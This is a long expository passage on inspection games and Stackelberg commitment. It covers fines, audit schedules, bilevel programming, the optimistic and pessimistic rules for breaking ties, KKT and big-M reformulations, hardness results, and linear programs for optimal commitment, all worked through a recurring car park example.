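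With very few inspectors, the fine no longer affects the result, which depends instead on the initial crime rate, and a low rate is the more dangerous starting point. If the rate starts below *c*/*r*, inspecting is unprofitable, and the inspectors may all stop before crime has risen enough to make it worthwhile. Everyone then turns to crime. If the rate starts above *c*/*r*, all the inspectors become active and crime disappears.

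Two features of the model limit how well its results apply to actual fines. Crime cannot return in the model once it has disappeared, but real populations have newcomers and people who try things nobody around them is doing, so it can return there. The model also divides every probability of switching by the largest possible payoff difference on either side, so a very large fine for citizens makes inspectors slower to switch. Large fines succeed in the model partly because of this slowness, and it is hard to see why real inspectors would take longer to change their habits because citizens face a bigger fine.

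### Letting the inspector commit

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966), published twenty-four years before Tsebelis's article, studies an inspector who can announce the inspection probabilities in advance. The other player has promised to perform a duty and so cannot openly threaten to break the promise. This makes the inspector the leader and the other player the follower.

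Suppose the regulator at car park A commits to checking each driver with a probability just above 0.6. Drivers then do better by complying than by violating, so they all buy permits. The regulator loses only the cost of the checks, about 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per driver. Without commitment, the loss is 2.

| Fine | Inspection rate | Violations without commitment | Violations with commitment | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment |
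|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 30% | 20% | 0% | 2 | 0.6 |

The inspection rate is practically the same with and without commitment. Drivers are indifferent between complying and violating at exactly 60 per cent, so an inspector who commits first can make them comply by inspecting slightly more often. An inspector who hasn't committed cannot do this, because if every driver complied, there would be no reason to inspect. In general, commitment lowers the inspector's loss from *c* to *cd*/*k*.

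With commitment the fine matters again, as it does in Becker's theory: doubling it halves the number of checks needed for full compliance.

The regulator has to publish the probabilities but keep each day's result secret. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) distinguishes committing to a random choice from choosing at random what to commit to. If the regulator drew lots each morning and then announced whether it would check, drivers would comply on the 60 per cent of days with checks and violate on the rest. The regulator's average loss would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, which is worse than with no commitment. The paper also covers how to compute the best commitment.

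Commitment helps compliance only if the leader wants compliance. Suppose the inspector earns 10 for each ticket and loses nothing when a violation goes unpunished, as in Rauhut's experiments. Without commitment, the equilibrium is the same as before, because only the difference between catching and missing a violator affects the inspector's choice. But if this inspector could commit, he would check slightly less than 60 per cent of the time. All drivers would then violate, and he would earn almost 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 per driver. The objective is again revenue, and commitment raises the violation rate from 20 to 100 per cent.

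### Inspections spread over several days

An inspector often has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, while the other side can count the visits already made. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version, with arms control as one application. The inspector has *m* inspections for *n* periods, and the game ends if an inspection coincides with a violation. A violator who gets away with it gains a reward, and one who gets caught loses *b* times that reward. The probability of inspecting in the first period is

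*S*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*S*(*n*, *m*),

where *S*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of C(*n*, *i*)*b*^(*m*−*i*) for *i* from 0 to *m*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. The same formula applies afterwards to the periods and inspections that remain.

For one visit in three days and *b* = 1, the inspector comes on the first day with probability 1/4. If the visit is still unused, the inspector comes on the second day with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the third. A driver who gains 30 from a violation and pays a fine of 60 if caught has a net loss of 30 when caught, so *b* = 1. If this driver wants to violate once, doing so on the first day yields 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 30 = 15 on average. Waiting for the visit and violating safely afterwards also yields 15 on average, because the visit comes before the last day half the time.

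Without commitment, the driver chooses at random between violating and complying while the visit is still to come. When the inspector commits to the schedule, the driver complies until the visit has taken place and then violates if any days are left, knowing that no other visit will follow. A violation therefore still occurs half the time, always without a ticket. Commitment makes the fine effective here too. With a fine of 120, *b* rises to 3 and the visit tends to come later, so the chance of a violation falls to a third.

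The inspector doesn't need to know how many violations the other side has planned, or whether any have already succeeded, because the formula depends only on *n*, *m* and *b*. This is useful in practice, since an inspector usually doesn't know what happened on days without an inspection.

### Whether a regulator can commit

The argument against commitment is that the inspector is tempted to stop inspecting once everyone complies. At car park A, staying away for a day would save the inspector 1.2 per driver. If drivers expect this, they will behave as they do in the game without commitment.

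A regulator usually has more ways to bind itself than the people it regulates do. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir argue in a 2002 handbook chapter on inspection games that an inspector can credibly announce a strategy and stick to it, whereas someone who intends to break the law cannot. An agency can publish its audit rule, so that outsiders notice if it audits less than the rule requires. It can also hire inspectors on long contracts or pay for inspections in advance, so that cancelling one saves little.

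Reputation can take the place of a contract. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models one long-lived inspector and a population of would-be criminals who consider only the short run and adjust gradually. An inspector who plans ahead gets the same payoff as one who could commit. Suppose that after a day without checks at car park A, all drivers violate the next day and then return to buying permits. The inspector saves 1.2 per driver on the first day. On the second, with checks back at 60 per cent, the loss per driver is 5.2 instead of 1.2. Skipping checks is therefore a mistake for any inspector who gives the next day's payoff more than 30 per cent of the weight of today's.

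However, Andreozzi (2008), in a working paper with the same title, found that a forward-looking inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one. This could happen if, like the inspector who earns 10 per ticket, the inspector gains from keeping drivers just willing to violate.

Commitment therefore seems a reasonable assumption for an agency that publishes its rates and deals with the same public for years. It is much less convincing for a single inspector whose superiors count tickets, or for a city that cuts the patrol budget whenever violations fall.

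### When it is better to respond

Even a regulator that can commit may prefer not to. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) considers offences that vary in size, such as thefts or oil spills, where catching the offender also undoes some of the harm. The enforcer can either commit to the same level of investigation for every case or choose the level after seeing how serious the offence is. If it waits, the offender moves first and is the leader. The offender knows that a bigger offence will bring a more thorough investigation, and so has a reason to limit its size.

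A simplified example shows how this can help the enforcer. A thief can steal any amount up to 100. The police recover the loot with probability *p* if they spend 80*p*² on the investigation, and they want to minimise their spending plus the average amount lost. At first there is no fine, so the thief only has to return the loot if caught.

If the police commit to a fixed *p* below 1, the thief takes all 100, since stealing less wouldn't lower the chance of getting caught. The police then do best with *p* = 0.625, for a total loss of 68.75. If they instead wait until after the theft, they will investigate a theft of *x* with probability *x*/160. The thief then expects to keep *x*(1 − *x*/160), which is largest at *x* = 80. The police investigate with probability 0.5 and lose 40 + 20 = 60 in total, which is less than if they commit first.

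If we add a fine equal to the amount stolen, a commitment to *p* just above 0.5 makes theft unprofitable and costs the police only about 20. If they wait, the thief takes 40, the police investigate with probability 0.25, and the total loss is 35, so commitment is now better. This agrees with Leshem and Tabbach's general result that an enforcer should stay flexible when the sanction is low enough. They also find that commitment is better when the cost of additional enforcement rises slowly.

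The argument holds only if the enforcer cannot commit to a full schedule, with more investigation for larger offences. If it could, it could promise the response it would have chosen anyway, so commitment could never leave it worse off. The enforcer must also see the size of the offence before deciding how much to investigate. A parking inspector who learns whether a car has a permit only by checking it cannot base the decision to check on whether there is an offence.

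Leshem and Tabbach suggest their model may help explain the rise in violence after Mexico's president, Felipe Calderón, committed to a campaign against drug trafficking at the end of 2006. Offenders who respond to a fixed level of enforcement may commit more crime than offenders who move first and try to avoid provoking stricter enforcement. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, since many other things could have increased the violence.

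### When audits stop

A commitment works only while people believe the regulator can carry it out. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, studies a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can audit regularly. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate, and a functioning one can raise its rate by trying harder. Each period without an audit makes the firm more inclined to think its inspector is constrained.

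For example, suppose drivers initially believe there is a 20 per cent chance that their inspector is constrained. A constrained inspector checks 10 per cent of the time, and a functioning one at full effort checks 60 per cent of the time, so drivers expect an inspection rate of 50 per cent. After one, two and three days without a check, the expected rate falls to 42, 32 and 23 per cent. With a gain of 30 and a fine of 100, the deterrence threshold is 30 per cent, so drivers start to violate after the third day, even if the inspector is functioning, made full effort and by chance carried out no checks.

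Lukyanov calls this combination of maximum effort and weak deterrence a *capacity trap*. In the full model, a firm that gets caught also loses all future opportunities to profit from violations, which gives it a reason to be careful. Under certain conditions on payoffs and beliefs, every firm that isn't committed to compliance still violates after a long enough run without audits. The run that guarantees this can be very long when firms care a great deal about the future, and Lukyanov does not show that such a run must happen.

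An audit that finds nothing has the opposite effect from no audit, because it shows that the inspector is able to act. In the example, one such audit after three days without any raises the expected inspection rate from 23 to 44 per cent, and drivers comply again. A regulator that publishes only its fines hides this evidence, because days when audits find nothing look the same in the record as days without audits.

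Lukyanov also compares enforcement systems that start with the same average audit rate. In the example, a constrained inspector could check 30 per cent of the time and a functioning one 55 per cent, which again gives an average of 50 per cent. If functioning inspectors keep up their effort, the expected rate stays above the 30 per cent threshold however many days pass without a check.

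## Bilevel programming from 1973: ties, existence and hardness

A regulator that can commit still has to find the best commitment. A line of algebra is enough for one car park, but many sites and many kinds of follower call for a general method. Bracken and McGill, two analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Virginia, gave an early general treatment in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints* (1973). They allowed the inner problem to be a linear program, a nonlinear one or certain kinds of game. They mostly looked for conditions that make the whole problem convex, so that a solution no small change can improve is also the best one overall. In August of the same year, they followed this with a report on military uses, *Defense Applications of Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints* (Bracken and McGill, 1973).

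The term "multi-level programming" came later. *An Explicit Solution to the Multi-Level Programming Problem*, a George Washington University report, credits Candler and Townsley with defining it, and a 1977 World Bank working paper by Candler and Norton used it for development policy. Bilevel programs are the two-level case. According to the George Washington report, such a program may have no solution even when the decision variables range over a closed and bounded set. This can happen because some followers are indifferent between choices, whereas an ordinary optimisation problem with a continuous objective always has a solution on such a set.

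### Two rules for ties

When a follower has several best responses, the instruction to maximise *F*(*x*, *y*) doesn't settle what the leader gets. The modeller has to say which response the follower picks. Under the *optimistic* rule it is the one that suits the leader best, so a policy *x* is worth

*F*⁺(*x*) = the largest *F*(*x*, *y*) over all *y* in *S*(*x*).

Under the *pessimistic* rule it is the one that is worst for the leader, and the policy is worth

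*F*⁻(*x*) = the smallest *F*(*x*, *y*) over all *y* in *S*(*x*).

An optimistic solution is a policy in *X* that maximises *F*⁺, and a pessimistic solution is one that maximises *F*⁻. Followers lose nothing under either rule, since the choice is only among responses that are equally good for them.

Game theorists say "strong" for optimistic and "weak" for pessimistic. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's policy maximises *F*⁺ and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In a weak one, the policy maximises *F*⁻ and the follower breaks ties against the leader. Loridan and Morgan used both words in the title of their 1996 paper, *Weak via Strong Stackelberg Problem*, which Marcotte and Savard (2001) cite in their encyclopedia entry *Bilevel Programming*.

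The leader's objective determines which response is better for the leader. A regulator that wants to prevent harm hopes indifferent drivers will comply, while one that wants revenue hopes they will break the rules.

### The car parks under both rules

This example uses the three car parks with the fine of 20 and the harm objective. The thresholds are 0.6 at A and 0.5 at B and C, and the inspection probabilities add up to at most 1. The table shows how many of the 250 units of harm the regulator can prevent for each set of car parks where drivers comply.

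| Where drivers comply | Indifferent drivers comply | Indifferent drivers violate |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | just under 92 | 92 |
| A | 132 | just under 132 |
| B | 130 | just under 130 |
| C | 120 | just under 120 |
| B and C | 150 | impossible |

The inspector doesn't have time to deter A together with B or C, because those thresholds add up to 1.1.

If drivers comply when indifferent, the regulator sends the inspector to B half the time and to C the other half. All 150 drivers at B and C buy permits, the 100 drivers at A violate without being inspected, and the policy prevents 150 units.

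If indifferent drivers violate, the same policy prevents only 75 units, because everyone violates and the inspector turns away half the drivers at B and C. Deterring drivers at both car parks would take more than 0.5 at each, which is impossible with one inspector. The regulator does better to deter drivers at A and use the remaining time at B. With 0.61 at A and 0.39 at B it prevents 100 + 0.39 × 80 = 131.2 units, and with 0.601 and 0.399 it prevents 131.92. It can get as close to 132 as it likes, but at exactly 0.6 the drivers at A violate and the total drops to 92. No policy attains 132, so the problem has no pessimistic solution.

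The regulator cannot break the tie by inspecting slightly more, because B and C already take up all of the inspector's time. The usual defence of the optimistic rule, that the leader can do this, therefore fails here. With 1 per cent more inspection, the regulator could put 0.505 on each and prevent 150 units under either rule. Raising the fine from 20 to 21 would also be enough, since it lowers the two thresholds to 0.488.

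This suggests that ties create a real gap, like the one between 150 and 132, only when the sites deterred under the best optimistic policy use up the inspection time exactly. If their thresholds add up to less than the available time, the regulator can inspect each of these sites slightly more than its threshold requires and take the extra time from elsewhere, with as small a loss as it likes. The rule for ties may still determine whether an exact optimum exists, but it hardly changes how much harm the regulator can prevent.

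For a regulator seeking revenue, how drivers break ties makes almost no difference. If indifferent drivers comply, the regulator inspects slightly less often, which makes them violate and also frees some time. In the basic security game, where the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, ties have no effect because whenever the attacker is indifferent between two objects, the defender is too.

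In practice, indifferent drivers would probably not all do the same thing. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026) mentions models of partial cooperation, which take a weighted average of the two rules. If a share *q* of indifferent drivers complies, the policy for B and C prevents 75 + 75*q* units, which is more than 132 only if *q* is above 0.76.

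In practice, inspection time rarely equals a threshold exactly, but small errors in estimating the gains are common. If drivers at B gain 20.5 rather than 20, their threshold is 0.506, and the 150-unit policy prevents only 110 units even if every indifferent driver complies. A regulator that puts 0.65 on A and 0.35 on B prevents 128 units as long as drivers at A gain less than about 37. The pessimistic rule is therefore reasonable for a regulator that knows the gains only roughly, although it guards against ties and not directly against errors.

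### When a best policy exists

Under the optimistic rule, the car-park problem has a best policy because, as policies approach a limit, the limit of their best responses is a best response to the limiting policy. Drivers at A comply when the inspection rate is 0.61, 0.601 or 0.6001, and complying is still a best response at 0.6. The rule lets the regulator choose among best responses, so it can set the rate at exactly 0.6 without losing compliance. Salas proves that an optimistic solution exists whenever the leader's policies form a closed and bounded set, both objectives are continuous, and the follower's available actions form a closed and bounded set that changes continuously with the policy. The car-park problem meets all of these conditions.

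The pessimistic rule needs the best-response set to be *lower semicontinuous*. This means that for each best response to a policy, every nearby policy must have a best response close to it. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) lists this as the stronger assumption that guarantees a pessimistic optimum. It fails at car park A, because violating is a best response at 0.6, but just above 0.6 the only best response is to comply.

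Salas also proves that a pessimistic solution exists when the follower's problem is linear and the leader's policy affects only the follower's constraints. This result doesn't cover the car parks, because a driver's payoff, (30 − 50*a*)*u*, multiplies the regulator's variable by the driver's. The payoff is linear in *u* for every fixed *a*, but Salas warns that a problem of this kind is not a linear bilevel program. In his example, the leader minimises |*x*| + *y*, and the follower chooses *y* between 0 and 1 to maximise *xy*. For *x* just below zero, the follower picks 0 and the leader's objective is close to 0. At *x* = 0 the follower is indifferent, and under the pessimistic rule the leader's objective jumps to 1. The leader therefore has no exact solution under this rule, but can get arbitrarily close to the optimistic minimum of 0. At the car parks, the pessimistic rule also leaves the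 regulator without an exact solution, and the best value the regulator can approach is worse than the optimistic one.

One remedy is to assume that followers don't notice small losses. Salas lets the follower choose any action within *ε* of the best one, and the leader's result under the worst of these actions then usually changes gradually with the policy. Suppose drivers may accept an average loss of up to 1 a day. At an inspection rate of 0.7, violating every day costs a driver at A an average of 5 a day, so the driver might violate on up to a fifth of days. The regulator's best policy is then 0.7 at A and 0.3 at B, which prevents 118 units. With a tolerance of 0.01, the best policy is 0.61 and 0.39, which prevents about 130.4. As the tolerance shrinks toward zero, the amount prevented approaches 132, and a best policy exists for every tolerance above zero. This assumption is also more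 plausible than assuming that drivers respond to a difference of a thousandth in the inspection rate.

### Turning two levels into one

Standard software cannot take "*y* is optimal for the follower" as a constraint. Several rewritings replace it with equations and inequalities.

The most common one uses the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, which describe the optimum of a constrained problem. At car park A, drivers choose *u* between 0 and 1 to maximise (30 − 50*a*)*u*. Each limit on *u* gets a *multiplier*, a number that measures how hard the driver pushes against it. With *λ* for the upper limit and *μ* for the lower one, the conditions are

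30 − 50*a* = *λ* − *μ*,
*λ*(1 − *u*) = 0 and *μu* = 0,
0 ≤ *u* ≤ 1, *λ* ≥ 0, *μ* ≥ 0.

If *a* is 0.4, the left-hand side of the first line is 10, so *λ* must be positive. Since *λ*(1 − *u*) = 0, *u* is then 1, and the drivers violate. If *a* is 0.8, the left-hand side is −10, so *μ* must be positive and *u* is 0. If *a* is 0.6, both multipliers are zero and *u* can be anything from 0 to 1.

The regulator now solves a single problem, choosing the inspection probabilities, the shares of violators and the multipliers together. This is the optimistic version, because the regulator can set *u* as it likes when *a* is 0.6. The equations in the second line are *complementarity constraints*, each of which requires at least one of two quantities to be zero. These constraints make the rewritten problem difficult because each one is a choice between two cases.

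The rewriting is exact if the follower's problem is convex and its constraints satisfy a *constraint qualification*, a condition which ensures that suitable multipliers exist. Linear constraints always satisfy one. Salas gives a simple example in which the constraint qualification fails. The leader minimises (*x* − 1)² + *y*², and the follower minimises *x*²*y* subject to *y*² ≤ 0. The follower can only choose *y* = 0, so the leader should choose *x* = 1. But the KKT conditions require *x*² + 2*μy* = 0, and with *y* = 0 this forces *x* to be 0. The rewritten problem therefore has solutions, but they all have *x* = 0 instead of the correct *x* = 1.

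A solver that improves its answer step by step can get stuck even when the reformulation is exact. In one of Salas's exercises, the leader minimises (*x* − 1)² + (*y* − 1)² and the follower's response is *y* = 1 − |*x*|. Raising *x* from 0 immediately lowers the leader's objective, which reaches its minimum at *x* = 0.5. In the KKT form, several multipliers are possible at *x* = 0. With some of them, *x* can only decrease unless the multipliers also change, so the solver stops at *x* = 0, where the objective is twice its minimum.

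**Mixed-integer form.** A yes-or-no variable can replace each pair of cases. For car park A, *u* itself can play this role:

30 − 50*a* = *λ* − *μ*,
0 ≤ *λ* ≤ *Mu*, 0 ≤ *μ* ≤ *M*(1 − *u*), *u* = 0 or 1.

*M*, the *big M*, is a fixed number at least as large as any value the multipliers need to take. If *u* is 1, *μ* has to be zero, and if *u* is 0, *λ* has to be zero. The harm prevented at A is 100(1 − *u* + *au*), which still contains the product *au*. The regulator can replace *au* with a new variable *p* that can be at most *a* and at most *u*. Since the regulator wants *p* to be large, *p* ends up equal to *au*. The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, which is linear except that some variables have to be whole numbers. Commercial solvers handle many of these well.

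At A, *λ* can be as large as 30, so *M* = 30 is enough. With *M* = 20, the conditions rule out every policy with *a* below 0.2, including the best one, which never inspects A. The solver then returns 132 units as the optimum without warning. Raising *M* to 25 as a check wouldn't reveal the error, because the answer stays at 132 until *M* reaches 30. Salas cites a 2019 counterexample by Pineda and Morales which shows that natural ways of raising *M* step by step can fail.

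A solver can also branch on the complementarity constraints directly, without *M*. It first drops them and solves the remaining problem, then splits on one constraint at a time, setting one of its two quantities to zero in each branch. Once it has a policy worth 150, it can discard any branch in which even the relaxed problem yields no more than that. In the worst case it has to examine every combination. Three car parks have eight combinations, including the five possible ones in the table above, and 30 sites would have more than a billion.

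**Strong duality and the value function.** Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program whose feasible solutions put a bound on the value of the original. *Strong duality* means that the two have equal values at their optima. For drivers at A, the dual is to find the smallest *λ* that is at least 0 and at least 30 − 50*a*. The single inequality

(30 − 50*a*)*u* ≥ *λ*

then replaces both complementarity constraints, because a driver's payoff can reach such a bound only if the driver's choice is optimal. The product of *a* and *u* remains.

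The *value function* *V*(*a*) is the highest payoff a driver can get under the policy. One way to rewrite the problem is to require the driver's choice *u* to satisfy (30 − 50*a*)*u* ≥ *V*(*a*). For drivers at A, *V*(*a*) is the larger of 0 and 30 − 50*a*, which has a kink at the threshold. This version is exact but often hard to use, because most problems have no known formula for *V*.

### Why linear bilevel programs are hard

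Linear bilevel programs are hard because a follower can force the leader to make yes-or-no choices. Suppose the leader picks *x* between 0 and 1, and the follower makes *y* as large as possible subject to *y* ≤ *x* and *y* ≤ 1 − *x*. The follower then sets *y* to the distance from *x* to the nearest whole number. If *y* carries a large enough penalty in the leader's objective, the leader has to set *x* to 0 or 1.

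Salas uses this to encode the knapsack problem, which is to select numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible without exceeding a limit. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a limit of 10, the best selection is 3 and 6, for a sum of 9. A leader who could take fractions could reach 10 with 3, 5 and a third of 6. In the bilevel version, this choice makes *y* one third for the last number, and a penalty of 37 per unit of *y* lowers the total to about −2.3, so the leader is better off with 9. A fast method for linear bilevel programs would therefore also solve every knapsack problem quickly, and the knapsack problem is NP-hard.

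The knapsack problem is hard only when its numbers can be very large. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, cites the stronger result that linear bilevel programs are *strongly NP-hard*, meaning they remain hard even if all the numbers are small. The same trick with *x* and *y* can encode any linear problem with yes-or-no variables, many of which are hard even with small numbers. Seeking only a local optimum doesn't avoid the difficulty, because checking whether a solution is locally optimal is also NP-hard.

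Not every leader–follower problem is hard. *Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts bilevel programs constrained by a linear program with games between one leader and one follower who each have a finite list of actions. Such games reduce to linear programming. The harm problem at the car parks fits neither description exactly, but it is also hard with many sites.

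Buchheim also put an upper limit on the hardness of linear bilevel programs by proving that deciding whether the leader can achieve a given value is in NP. Many researchers had assumed this because mixed-integer reformulations were common, but Buchheim knew of no published proof. A proof is needed because the obvious evidence for a "yes", a good policy and the follower's response to it, might take too many digits to write down.

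Buchheim instead uses as evidence a *basis* of the follower's problem, which is a list of the variables that determine one corner of the set of possible responses. For a given basis, solving a linear program shows whether some policy makes that corner optimal for the follower and achieves the target value. In the car park example, a list of the sites where drivers comply can be used in a similar way. For the list "B and C", solving a linear program gives the probabilities 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Each list is easy to check, but finding the right one is hard because there are exponentially many.

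The same approach works under the pessimistic rule, but the evidence must also include bases that certify the worst response. If both levels also contain integer decisions, the problem becomes harder still, and even checking that a proposed response is optimal for the follower is NP-hard.

The proof also clarifies what one can know about the big *M*. Buchheim gives formulas that easily compute an *M* that is certainly large enough. Checking whether a given *M* is large enough is harder. In 2020, Kleinert and colleagues showed that this problem is *co-NP-complete*, which means it is among the hardest in co-NP, the class in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no". They concluded that no fast general method could compute a correct *M* either, unless P = NP. Buchheim points out that this doesn't follow, because computing a large enough *M* can be easy even if checking a given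 one is hard.

In a problem with whole-number data, let the follower have *r* constraints, let *W* be the largest number in the constraint coefficients, and let *Q* be the largest number in the follower's objective. A safe bound for the part of *M* that limits the multiplier terms is

*Q*(1 + *r*! × *r* × *Wʳ*),

where *r*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *r*. For ten constraints and no number above 10, this is about 3.6 × 10¹⁸. It is quick to compute and short to write down, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so a solver could not use it reliably. Buchheim's result settles the theoretical question. In practice, a modeller still does better to derive *M* from the problem, as with the 30 at car park A.

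### Pessimistic problems in 2025 and 2026

Researchers long regarded the pessimistic version as much harder than the optimistic one because it seems to have three levels: the leader chooses a policy, the follower finds the best responses, and the one worst for the leader then occurs. Zeng reformulated it as an optimistic problem with two levels. The leader chooses a policy and a benchmark response. A modified follower then picks the action that is worst for the leader among those at least as good for the real follower as the benchmark.

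Suppose the inspection rate at A is 0.7, so that violating on a share *u* of days costs a driver 5*u* on average. If the regulator names full compliance as the benchmark, the modified follower has to comply, because every other action is worse for the driver. If the benchmark is violating on half the days, the modified follower can violate on any share of days up to half. The regulator therefore has no reason to name a benchmark that isn't a best response. The modified follower then picks the best response that is worst for the regulator, as the pessimistic rule requires. Ties no longer matter, because the modified follower's goal is the opposite of the regulator's.

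*Applicability of the MPCC approach to Zeng reformulations of nonlinear pessimistic bilevel programming* (Parra and Salas, 2026) gives a short proof that the two problems have the same optimal policies. The reformulation therefore has no optimum when the original problem has none, so 132 still cannot be attained at the car parks.

Parra and Salas then ask whether the KKT conditions can be applied to Zeng's version. This can fail in nonlinear problems, because the benchmark constraint may shrink the modified follower's choices to a single point where two curves touch, and suitable multipliers may not exist there. They fix this by letting the modified follower fall short of the benchmark by up to a small *ε*, which restores the constraint qualification if the original constraints satisfied it.

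The relaxed problem may have no solution even when the original has one. In one of their examples, the leader minimises *x* + *y*, with *x* between 0 and 1. The follower wants *y* as close to zero as possible and can choose a positive *y* only if *x* is 0. The original problem has the solution *x* = 0, where *x* + *y* is 0. After the relaxation, *y* can be as large as √*ε* when *x* is 0 but is still 0 for every positive *x*, so the leader wants the smallest positive *x*, which doesn't exist.

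Parra and Salas therefore work with nearly optimal solutions and let both the relaxation and the permitted error shrink to zero. Any policy that these solutions approach is optimal for the original problem if the leader's worst-case cost never jumps up at a limit. At the car parks, this cost jumps up at the thresholds, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The procedure also requires solutions that are nearly the best overall, and they don't offer an algorithm for finding these.

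*On Coupling Constraints in Pessimistic Linear Bilevel Optimization* (Henke, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) deals with limits on the leader that depend on what the follower does. For example, a city might require that no more than 100 drivers violate. If indifferent drivers comply, the policy with 0.5 at B and at C meets this requirement exactly. Under the pessimistic rule, the requirement must hold for every best response, and no policy for the car parks meets it.

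For linear bilevel programs, Henke and colleagues show that such requirements don't make the pessimistic problem fundamentally harder. They use Zeng's idea to give each requirement its own modified follower, who tries to break it. They then replace the requirements with a large penalty for breaking them, which gives an optimistic problem without requirements, and convert that into a pessimistic problem without requirements. All these problems have the same best policies, so a method for solving any one type can solve the others.

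In a pessimistic problem, the leader minimises its cost assuming the follower chooses, among its best responses, the one that maximises that cost. Stein and Zemkoho replace this inner maximisation with a dual minimisation problem, which lets them merge the two levels into one minimisation without complementarity constraints or value functions. When the follower's problem is linear and the leader's objective is quadratic, the result is a quadratic problem with linear constraints, which standard solvers can handle. The method doesn't work for the optimistic problem, because its inner problem is already a minimisation.

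A version of this step for car park A shows how the dual behaves near a missing optimum. For inspection rates *a* above 0.6, the dual contains a multiplier *w* on the drivers' losses from violating. Confirming that no harm remains at A requires *w* to be at least 100(1 − *a*)/(50*a* − 30), which is 78 at a rate of 0.61 and 798 at 0.601. This bound grows without limit as the rate approaches 0.6, so a solver heading towards 132 would report ever larger multipliers and never converge.

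In preliminary experiments on a selection of problems, Stein and Zemkoho's version often did better than existing global methods. It can satisfy a standard constraint qualification that other single-level versions systematically fail, but a common test for confirming local optimality fails at every candidate point. Stein and Zemkoho conclude that pessimistic problems need not be harder than optimistic ones. Pessimistic problems are still hard in the worst case, because the follower in the knapsack construction never has more than one best response and the proof of NP-hardness therefore applies under either rule.

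## Linear programs for optimal commitment, and what a variable fine does to them

Bilevel programs are generally hard to solve, but they are easy when the leader faces one follower who chooses from a short list of actions. For each action, the leader works out the best way to induce it, then keeps the best result. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published this method in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2006), and the algorithms for audits and patrols build on it. The method is harder to apply when there are many types of follower or when the regulator chooses the fine as well as the inspection rate.

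### One program for each response

Conitzer illustrates the value of commitment with a game in which each side has two actions.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | leader 1, follower 1 | leader 3, follower 0 |
| Leader plays D | leader 0, follower 0 | leader 2, follower 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays U, which is better for her whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays L, so the leader gets 1. If she commits to D, the follower plays R and she gets 2. She does better still by committing to a random choice between U and D. Let *p* be the probability that she plays U.

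L is a best response for the follower when *p* ≥ 1 − *p*. Under this constraint the leader maximises 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), so she sets *p* = 1 and gets 1. R is a best response when 1 − *p* ≥ *p*. She then maximises 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so she sets *p* = 0.5 and gets 2.5. The second result is better, so she plays U and D with equal probability. The follower is then indifferent, and the optimistic rule has him choose R. If she doesn't trust the rule, she can play U 49 per cent of the time and get 2.49.

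In general, let *U*(*i*, *j*) be the leader's payoff and *V*(*i*, *j*) the follower's when the leader plays *i* and the follower plays *j*. For a chosen follower action *j*\*, the leader solves

maximise the sum over *i* of *pᵢU*(*i*, *j*\*),
subject to the sum over *i* of *pᵢ*[*V*(*i*, *j*\*) − *V*(*i*, *j*)] ≥ 0 for every *j*,
with probabilities *pᵢ* that are at least 0 and add up to 1.

The first constraint makes *j*\* a best response. Since *j*\* is fixed, the payoffs are known numbers and the *pᵢ* are the only unknowns, so this is a linear program. If the follower would never play *j*\*, the program has no solution and the leader skips it. If the follower has 50 actions, the leader has 50 linear programs to solve, which a computer can do in polynomial time.

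*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala) describes the method geometrically. The follower's best responses divide the space of leader strategies into flat-sided regions, one for each follower action. The leader's payoff jumps at the borders but is linear inside each region, so each linear program searches one region. Checking a grid of strategies instead would be impractical for a leader with many actions. With ten actions and probabilities in steps of one per cent, the grid would contain about 4.3 trillion strategies.

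With a fine of 50, the inspector at car park A in the inspection game needs to solve two linear programs. To make drivers comply, he minimises his loss of 2*s* subject to 30(1 − *s*) − 20*s* ≤ 0, which gives *s* = 0.6 and a loss of 1.2. If he lets them violate, his smallest possible loss is 5.2, so he makes them comply.

The method can also handle some followers who don't maximise their average payoff. *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (White, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) studies a follower who only wants to reach some minimum payoff and picks the action most likely to achieve it. The leader still solves one linear program per action, with the probability of reaching the minimum in place of *V*. In simulations with random payoffs, leaders did better on average against such followers. White and colleagues prove that the leader never does worse if she has to commit to a fixed action,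 and they claim the same for random strategies without proof. Car park A is a counterexample to the claim about random strategies. A driver who insists on gaining at least 10 can do so only by violating when the inspector stays away. Deterring him therefore requires inspecting with certainty, at a loss of 2 instead of 1.2.

### Combining the programs

Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk merged the separate linear programs into one in 2011. The leader now tells the follower which action to take, and the variables are the probabilities *pᵢⱼ* that she plays *i* and recommends *j*:

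maximise the sum over *i* and *j* of *pᵢⱼU*(*i*, *j*),
subject to the sum over *i* of *pᵢⱼ*[*V*(*i*, *j*) − *V*(*i*, *j*′)] ≥ 0 for every *j* and *j*′,
with all *pᵢⱼ* at least 0 and adding up to 1.

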